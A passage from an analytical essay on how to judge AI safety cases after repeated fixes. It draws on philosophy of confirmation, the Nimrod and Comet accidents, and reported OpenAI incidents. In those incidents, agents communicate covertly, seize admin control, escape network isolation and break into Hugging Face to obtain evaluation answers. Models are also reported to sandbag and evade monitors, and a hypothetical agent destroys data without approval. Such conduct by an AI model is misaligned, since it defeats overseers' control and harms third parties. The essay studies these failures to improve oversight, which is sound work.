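Now suppose the training leaves both rates alone but teaches the model to recognise 90% of the tests:

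0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%

The measured failure rate has fallen by almost three quarters, but the model would behave in real use exactly as it did before.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. They examined how the models did on held-out tests and how evaluation awareness affected the results. Held-out tests show whether a model has learned more than its training examples. But a model can recognise an unfamiliar test as a test, so a good result may still depend on evaluation awareness.

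In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues dealt with this by rejecting any method that increased evaluation awareness. This would rule out the fix in the example, where the whole improvement came from a rise in recognition from 30% to 90%. The check is only as reliable as the measure of awareness. It also doesn't remove any awareness the model had from the start, so the rate measured after the fix may still underestimate the rate in real use.

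How well a fix works can also depend on the type of task. In a study Anthropic published in November 2025 of misalignment that arose from reward hacking, ordinary safety training helped more in tests that resembled a chat than in agentic ones. A developer who had retested such a model only in chats would have had good evidence about its behaviour in chats. To claim that the misalignment was gone, the developer would also have needed the auxiliary hypothesis that good behaviour in chats carries over to work with tools, and the agentic tests counted against that hypothesis.

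Researchers can try to settle such questions by reading a model's written reasoning, but this has limits. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. It could also sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They make a clean transcript weaker evidence that Astra doesn't evade monitoring unprompted, though they don't show that it does.

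### A repair that held for two days

A sequence of failures and fixes at OpenAI between July and September 2026 provides a different sort of evidence, because the later tests were events that nobody had designed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the beginning to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately had started leaving one another notes in an internal service that supplied software packages. Some also used the service to reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that someone, in fact the agents, had taken administrator-level control of it.

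OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used to gain control, and removed a shared login from new workloads. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by exploiting a separate flaw OpenAI hadn't known about. Later that day they had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to their evaluation tasks.

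The repair itself seems to have worked as designed. The agents' attempts to regain administrator rights on 9 July failed, and when they succeeded on 13 July, they used another flaw. But by restarting the evaluations, OpenAI was relying on a much broader claim, that the environment would now keep the agents off the internet, and this claim was false. The three failed attempts on 6 July had provided little support for it. If agents had a 20% chance of getting through on each independent attempt, they would still fail three times in a row about half the time.

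The repair also left the model unchanged. The research model behind most of the July activity had trained during the weeks when the notes and the internet access were available. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a retrospective review, which found that attempts to probe the environment and severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In the terms used for the misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic, both the set-up and the model were at fault, but OpenAI had blamed only the set-up and fixed part of it.

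OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July repair did not know about the message board or its significance, although another team had noticed some of this activity in late May. If they had known, they could have considered a rival explanation of the outage, that the agents had learned to look for ways out, and asked what would happen when one was closed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore covered the second failure but not the decisions made during the first repair or the changes OpenAI announced afterwards.

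### What OpenAI knew when it resumed training

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day. It then locked away the research model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant OpenAI did not repair and release the model, so there is no straightforward comparison of it before and after a fix.

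OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described the changes. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It now required stronger isolation for code that models write, and had designed new network controls so that taking over one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. Automated monitors would examine the actions and available reasoning of its more capable models whenever those models used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff were expected to pause the activity if a monitor raised the most serious type of alert and they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was false.

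These safeguards were meant to do more than patch the flaw that the agents had found. OpenAI told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). The company was also preparing for Astra, which it thought might have critical cybersecurity abilities. Having a reason apart from the failure makes the changes less ad hoc, in the philosophers' terms, but only tests could show whether they are effective.

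OpenAI replayed the incident to test whether its safeguards would have caught it. Its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording OpenAI tested. The company already offered this system to customers before the incident but had not switched it on in the evaluations. OpenAI had not designed the system to fit these recordings, so the result is use-novel evidence that it can detect such behaviour.

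The evidence on the monitors of the models' reasoning is less clear. OpenAI says the version it was running in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it also says it had used hindsight from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this type of behaviour. To the extent that the August version included those improvements, OpenAI was testing the monitor on a replay of the failure it had used to adjust it. The test is then good evidence that the monitor would catch the same events again, but much weaker evidence that it would catch the next incident.

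Replays are also limited because the recorded agents cannot respond when a safeguard blocks them, while real agents can try something else, as they did on 8 July. The same limit applies to OpenAI's test of a fix to a different model, designed for long-running tasks, which it made after pausing the model's internal use. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new controls caught far more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI considered the ones they missed to be of low severity. This result supports the narrow claim about those environments.

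For Astra, OpenAI built a new test from the July failure. The evaluation that the agents had been trying to solve contained 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

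(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The agents mostly looked for a way out when they were stuck, so a retest with ordinary tasks would have looked reassuring but revealed very little. OpenAI chose the hardest tasks and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure that a model could attack instead of doing its work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach these targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

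The difference is far too large to be luck. If Astra had shared Sol's rate of 56%, the chance of no attempts in even ten independent tests would have been 0.44¹⁰, or about 1 in 3,700. But a small rate for Astra is much harder to rule out, as it was for the reactor software. Comparing two different models also doesn't isolate the effect of any one change in training. And if Astra was better than Sol at recognising honeypots, part of the difference could come from evaluation awareness.

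The honeypots used a simulation built around one evaluation to test whether a model would attack its surroundings when a task was too hard. This test was broader than a replay of the original incident, since the model could choose what to do, but much narrower than the claim that OpenAI's models will stay within their permissions during training. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, with its new safety and security requirements in place.

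### The September failure

On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions. Its task, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, was to identify a person from biographical details using a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned unrelated results, the agent guessed which benchmark the task came from and looked for the answer in the benchmark's files. It then tested its network access, found a gap in the filtering, and used it to reach a public chatbot. It asked the chatbot a trial question about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked about ways to get wider access.

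OpenAI said its safety case for the run assumed that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. The second seems to have held, since an alert reached a human reviewer. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which caused confusion about whether anybody should stop it. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the agent was an internal research model.

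Whether this contradicted the August fix depends on which of its claims we consider:

| Claim behind a fix | What happened afterwards | Did it contradict the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Early July: the known route to administrator control is closed | Agents regained control by another route | No |
| Early July: evaluations can resume without agents reaching the internet | Agents reached it within two days | Yes |
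| August: one compromise does not by itself give internet access | In September one gap in the filtering gave limited access | Not literally, but it defeated the purpose |
| August: monitors will detect unauthorised access | An alert reached a reviewer | No |
| August: staff will pause a serious case promptly | The automatic stop failed, and the manual one took hours | Yes, if the 30-minute rule covered this alert |
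| August: better training will keep models within their permissions | A model still in training went outside them | It counts against the claim but doesn't refute it |

The promise in the third row holds if read literally, but then it is useless for the decision it was meant to support. A defender of the August changes could point out that OpenAI had promised protection against a *compromised* workload or service, and that in September the agent used a service that was working as somebody had configured it. But to train a model safely without internet access, OpenAI needed the model to have no access, whether or not anything had been compromised. The technical report had also gone further than the August post. It said that technical controls prohibited high-risk workloads from getting even indirect access, and it described two separate layers of network isolation.

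If those layers covered this training run, one gap should not have been enough to allow this access. If OpenAI hadn't yet extended them to the run, the failure reflects less on their design than on the decision to run the model before they were ready. After the incident OpenAI added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access, which suggests that the earlier layers did not protect this route. It would also be useful to know whether the gap existed before August or the changes themselves opened it. The technical report warned that accidental gaps often appear when somebody changes a system, and if that happened here, the fix did harm.

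The flaws in July and September were different, but the behaviour was similar. In both cases the agents were stuck, looked for the answer to the evaluation instead of working it out, and tried to get past the restrictions when they couldn't find it. This makes it less plausible that each incident was a separate accident of network configuration. The hypothesis that the models tend to do this when stuck explains both incidents, and it predicts that the tendency will remain after another gap in the restrictions is closed.

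OpenAI seems to have given that possibility some weight. It decided not to resume training this model "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour". So the fault wasn't simply that training had rewarded the wrong thing, as it sometimes had before July. But training takes time to work, and a model that breaks a rule halfway through might have stopped doing so by the end. OpenAI gave up the chance to find out whether this one would have, which is sensible if continuing the training is dangerous.

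The September incident did much less damage than the July one. In July, the alert that exposed the agents' activity came 11 days after they regained internet access, and by then they had broken into another company. In September, the agent got answers to 19 questions it sent to a chatbot, after some failed attempts. Better monitoring may explain part of the difference. The tasks may also explain part of it, since the September agent was looking up a person, while the July agents were practising attacks on software and had many other agents to help them.

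OpenAI also stopped more of its work than it had in early July. It paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for others. The search for other gaps tested the broader claim as well as the narrow repair, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have done anything comparable in the two days before evaluations resumed in July. The safety reviews it had introduced by November could also help test the broader claim, if reviewers ask for evidence of it before a model moves to its next stage.

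### Why these cases give no success rate

These cases are not a representative sample of fixes, so the share that worked does not show how often fixes work in general. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had public benchmarks, since their agents needed scores to improve. The OpenAI sequence has an unusually full public record because agents attacked another company and the attack became public. A fix that works for years produces no incident report, and a developer may never disclose one that fails without causing a public incident.

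Outsiders don't know how many incidents there have been. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had said nothing for weeks about an earlier case in which its agents took over an outside site to exchange messages. In a letter to the company, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a *Time* report in which an OpenAI employee said that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally. Blumenthal asked for a list of every case in which the company's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation.

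The public record could make fixes look much less reliable than they are. Suppose a developer makes 200 fixes and 20 fail. If half of the failures become public but only 5 of the successes do, an outsider sees 10 failures among 15 fixes, a failure rate of 67% when the real rate is 10%. Research papers may instead understate the failure rate, because researchers tend to report the best of many attempts. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the best method for a fault was the one that scored highest out of roughly 150.

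Even with a complete list, whether a fix counts as a success would depend on what it was claimed to do. The repair of early July closed a known route, but it failed if the claim was that the agents could no longer reach the internet.

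## How should a safety case with repeated fixes be assessed?

A safety case revised after several failures may have a good answer to every known problem, even though the system keeps failing. A reviewer has to decide how much weight those answers deserve. Safety engineers have methods for recording doubts and resolving them one at a time, but to judge a series of fixes, the reviewer also needs some of the philosophers' results about added hypotheses.

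### Counting the doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), argue that we should trust a claim only to the extent that we have eliminated reasons to doubt it. Engineers now call this approach eliminative argumentation, and it sorts these reasons, called defeaters, into three kinds. A *rebutting* defeater is a counterexample to the claim, an *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an *undercutting* defeater is a circumstance in which the claim could be false even if the evidence is correct.

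Their example is a medical device whose makers claim its keypad markings are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the keypad and found no ambiguities, but they may have reviewed an earlier design, which would undermine the evidence. The logs contain no user errors, but the users may have been unusual, which would undercut the inference. The example contains six such doubts, and the engineers have eliminated four. Goodenough and colleagues care most about the two that remain. They write the result as 4|6, or "4 out of 6", and stress that it isn't a fraction or the probability that the claim is true.

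On their view, a passed test is evidence of safety only if we know which doubt it eliminates. This view is useful after a fix, because the doubt about the earlier design then applies to every test result from before the fix.

The count is a poor guide to a system with repeated fixes. Suppose a system has failed three times and its developers have fixed each fault. If the reviewer lists only the three failures as defeaters, the score is 3|3, the highest possible. But the list omits the most important doubt, which is that the failures may share a cause that is still present.

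Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, explains that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen meant such scores only as rankings. Cohen ordered the tests for a field so that each added a new kind of circumstance to those before it. His example was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch trained bees to find food on blue card, then varied the shape and smell of the food source to check that the bees weren't relying on those instead. In Cohen's system, repeating a test can reveal a mistake, but only a test that adds a new kind of circumstance can raise a hypothesis's grade. By the same reasoning, running a repaired AI model 1,000 times on the prompt it had failed would provide little evidence about how it handles other prompts.

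### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter way of building safety cases. They want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its denial, and recommend judging this with *confirmation measures* from philosophy. One is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. Another, due to John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not-*c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not-*c*)]

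where *c* is the claim and *e* the evidence. It is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for evidence that is equally probable either way, and negative for evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" or "high" to numbers.

They apply the idea to a test oracle, which testers use to decide whether a program's output is correct. Suppose the oracle worked well on the previous version of a system, but some of the requirements have changed since. Without further information, its earlier success is no evidence of how it handles the new requirements, so they give it a weight of zero. They also replace the claim that a system "passed N tests" with the claim that it passed N in a row and had no other failures, which rules out the repeated attempts that Littlewood and Wright warned about.

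*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes what to do when a defeater turns out to be correct. Developers must change the safety case, and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw as a small residual risk. They can then mark the defeater as "addressed" and keep it as a comment for later reviewers. Deciding which part of the case to change is an engineering version of Duhem's problem, and according to the paper it "cannot be reduced to calculation".

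Keeping the comments is sensible, but they no longer affect whether the software counts the top claim as supported. A case with three addressed defeaters can therefore get the same result as one that never had any, and a reviewer has to read the comments together to notice a pattern.

Few people seem to rely on the method so far. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to frontier AI, cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence.

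### When the conclusion comes first

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), which investigated the loss for the British government, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The review also found that the safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

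That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed to the loss. The aircraft did not have all three flaws until 1989, so earlier flights could not show whether the combination was dangerous. Earlier incidents should also have served as warnings.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks safety cases encourage this kind of mistake. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommends that they try to show that it is unsafe instead. Haddon-Cave had a similar aim when he proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but the UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave*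 (2014) lists the new name among the four it rejected.

Some engineers already work the way Leveson recommends. According to *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software company BlackBerry QNX asks the engineer who writes a safety case to argue that the system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps the search for faults. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team could build a "countercase" against the main claim.

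These methods reduce the bias but can't remove it, because people can also choose their doubts selectively. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which people writing a safety case list minor doubts they can easily answer and leave out serious ones. Barrett and colleagues call a case *pathologically coherent* if it is coherent only because its writers have ignored or suppressed something. They suggest asking whether the case became coherent by narrowing the system's boundary, and whether it absorbs anomalies too easily. Both questions are relevant to a case that has been fixed repeatedly.

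### Arguing for a root cause

A root-cause argument is an argument that a particular fault produced a failure and that removing the fault will prevent similar failures. Lee and colleagues' classification of AI safety arguments includes causal arguments and abductive reasoning, which is inferring an explanation from the facts it would explain.

An investigator can usually find several explanations that fit a failure, so fit alone doesn't establish the cause. The investigator should name the most plausible rivals and look for a result that they don't all predict, as OPERA's physicists did when they used muons to check the loose fibre. The investigator should also ask whether the proposed cause could have produced a failure of this size, and whether it was present in similar cases where nothing went wrong.

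### A review procedure

The table sets out a procedure for reviewing a safety case after a fix. The last column shows which steps are already recommended in assurance practice and which are inferred here from the philosophy of confirmation.

| Step | What the reviewer asks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recover the old claim | What did the case claim before the failure, and for what conditions? | Gohar and colleagues recommend recording versions. Comparing the old claim with the new one is inferred. |
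| 2. Judge the failure | How much more probable was it if the claim was false than if it was true? | Assurance 2.0 asks this about evidence. Asking it about a whole series of failures is inferred. |
| 3. Date the assumptions | Which ones did the authors add after the failure? | Gohar and colleagues date defeaters. Dating assumptions is inferred. |
| 4. Find independent evidence | What supports each added assumption, apart from the failure it explains? | Assurance 2.0 requires evidence for assumptions. Setting the failure aside is inferred. |
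| 5. Derive a prediction | What should happen in a new situation if the explanation is right, but not if a rival is? | Inferred |
| 6. Test the prediction | Does it hold in cases that nobody used to design the fix? | Inferred |
| 7. Revise the case | If the prediction fails, should the authors lower their confidence or claim less? | Assurance 2.0 requires a revision. Lowering confidence in the central claim as well is inferred. |

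The reviewer needs to start with the old claim, because a fix can change what the safety case is about without anyone noticing. If the new claim is weaker, the reviewer also has to check whether it still justifies the decision to use the system.

Reviewers can use the date an assumption was added to identify assumptions whose only evidence might be the failure they explain. A late date doesn't by itself count against an assumption. OPERA's explanation, for example, came after the anomaly and was correct.

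The procedure as a whole is a proposal. It would be worth testing whether reviewers who follow it make better decisions.

### Three failures and three patches

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its servers. The safety case claims that the agent will not destroy customers' data without a manager's approval, and the agent's instructions contain this rule.

In March the agent deletes a backup folder to free up disk space. The company decides the agent mistook the backups for temporary files, and blocks it from deleting backup folders. In April the agent overwrites a table of customer records during an upgrade. The company blames a confusing command and blocks it. In May the agent cancels a storage subscription to save money, which erases an archive. The company blames the supplier's website for not showing a warning, and blocks the agent from changing subscriptions.

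By June the safety case claims that the agent will not delete backup folders, overwrite customer tables or cancel storage without approval. This claim only lists the repairs already made. The original claim covered all customer data, and customers still rely on that broader claim.

Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, so the reviewer should look at the series. After the March fix, suppose she is 90% sure that the failure was an isolated mistake, and gives 10% to a general tendency to ignore the approval rule. If the mistake was isolated, she expects another failure in any given month with probability 0.1. If the tendency is general, the probability is 0.6, and blocking one action hardly lowers it because there are many other ways to destroy data. The failures in April and May then have a combined Bayes factor of

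(0.6 / 0.1)² = 36

in favour of a general tendency. The odds move from 9 to 1 against it to 4 to 1 in favour, so its probability is now 0.8. The chance of another failure in June is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%, even though the company has fixed everything that it knows about.

The company reruns the three tasks that went wrong, and the agent passes. But the blocks guarantee this result whether or not the agent respects the rule. Both probabilities in the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure are therefore 1, so the result has zero weight as evidence for the original claim.

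The company's explanation for March makes a prediction that nobody has tested. If the agent mistook the backups for temporary files, it should leave clearly labelled customer files alone. The reviewer asks for 20 new tests on a copy of the servers, with clearly labelled files that none of the blocks protect. The agent deletes files without approval in six of the tests, so the company should withdraw its explanation and claim only that the blocks stop three particular actions. It should also remove the agent's access to customer data until the company has a better argument.

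### The same failures with a common cause

Suppose that in June an engineer at the company notices that all three failures happened late in long sessions. The agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a program occasionally replaces the older part of a session with a summary. In all three logs, the summary left out the approval rule.

This is promising, but any three failures have something in common, and the engineer looked for it after they had happened. All three could also be explained by the agent following rules less reliably during long tasks. Having the program summarise a *short* session would test the two explanations. We would expect the agent to start breaking rules there too, including rules unrelated to data, if the summary is the cause, but not if the cause is the length of the task.

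The engineers set up 80 short sessions in a simulation. The agent's instructions forbid it to email customers, but each task gives it a reason to do so. They choose 40 sessions at random and force a summary early in each. The agent sends emails in 12 of these 40 and in none of the others. If the summaries made no difference, the chance of all 12 falling in that group would be about 1 in 11,000.

The company then changes the program to restore the full list of rules after every summary. Another team, which had no part in the fix, writes 300 long sessions in which the agent could break various rules. It breaks none. If these sessions are independent and resemble real work, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the agent breaks a rule in fewer than 1% of such sessions. The company still can't claim that the agent will never destroy data without approval.

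The reviewer's calculation after May was the same in this version, and the reviewer was right to suspect a general tendency. The three failures still count against the original claim about the old agent, even though the company has found their common cause. The company has a better case because its new fix addresses the tendency, and because the tests could have shown that the explanation was wrong. It can keep the three blocks as extra protection, but it should remove the stories about temporary files, a confusing command and a bad website from the safety case.

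### Does a safe system need a true explanation?

An engineer might reply that this procedure confuses engineering with science, since engineers aim for safety rather than a true theory. Aviation became much safer because people fixed what had gone wrong in accidents. Similarly, the block on deleting backup folders protects them even if the company is mistaken about why the agent deleted one.

This is right about the block, and it would be foolish to leave a known danger in place while waiting for an explanation. A company can also sometimes stop relying on a claim instead of defending it. If the agent cannot reach customer data, the data's safety no longer depends on whether the agent obeys its instructions.

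But a safety case must also cover failures that haven't happened yet. The block on backup folders gives no reason to expect the agent to spare the archive. To predict that, the company needs either a protection that also covers the archive or a correct explanation of why the agent destroys data.

The history of aviation supports finding the cause of a failure more than it supports patching. In January 1954 a Comet, the first type of jet airliner in service, broke up near Elba. Investigators did not know why, so engineers modified the other Comets to guard against the causes they thought most likely, including fire. Flights resumed in March, and about two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples.

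Investigators then put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including its real ones, from a fatigue crack that started at the corner of an opening. Wreckage from the Comet that crashed near Elba showed that fatigue had broken its cabin too. The earlier modifications may have protected well against fire, but they did nothing to prevent fatigue in the cabin.

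Fixes are also easier to trust in aviation because aircraft of the same type are nearly alike and make so many flights that a fault which survives a fix has many chances to appear. An AI agent may try another route when something blocks it, which a metal part can't do when an engineer strengthens the part next to it. Barrett and colleagues also stress that moving from everyday reliability to the level of aviation takes much more rigour and evidence. A developer who cites aviation's success as a reason to trust fixes should therefore be able to point to comparable investigations and operating experience.

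### When layers of fixes are enough

Layers of fixes can make a system safe even if no one can fully explain the failures, as long as the fixes work whatever the cause and don't all fail together. The company in the example could copy customer data every hour to a separate system that the agent can't reach. It could then recover nearly everything, whether the agent deleted the originals because of a bad summary or for some other reason. This protection has its own auxiliary hypotheses, for example that the copies are complete and that the agent can't obtain the password. The company can test these without knowing why the agent deletes things.

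The three blocks are much less independent. If each one works by recognising a forbidden command, an agent may get past them all by writing its own program that does what the command would have done. A second AI model that checks the agent's actions would help, but it might miss the same dangers as the agent if the two had similar training.

Suppose each of two layers misses 1 dangerous action in 100. If their misses are independent, both layers miss 1 in 10,000. If half of each layer's misses come from a weakness the layers share, both miss about 1 in 200, which is 50 times as many. A third layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce this rate.

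Gohar and colleagues give the example of a drone that combines radar, cameras and radio signals from other aircraft to avoid collisions. Its safety case assumed that using several sensors would make detection more reliable. But when the sensors were poorly calibrated, combining their data made the errors worse, and the drone sometimes took too long to turn away.

A developer can look for a shared weakness by testing both layers on the same 10,000 dangerous actions and recording which ones each layer misses. If each layer misses 100 and the misses are independent, we would expect about one miss in common. Fifty in common would reveal a shared weakness, even though each layer had caught 99% of the actions. One in common would be reassuring about the kinds of action tested, but the layers might still share a weakness that none of those actions exposed.
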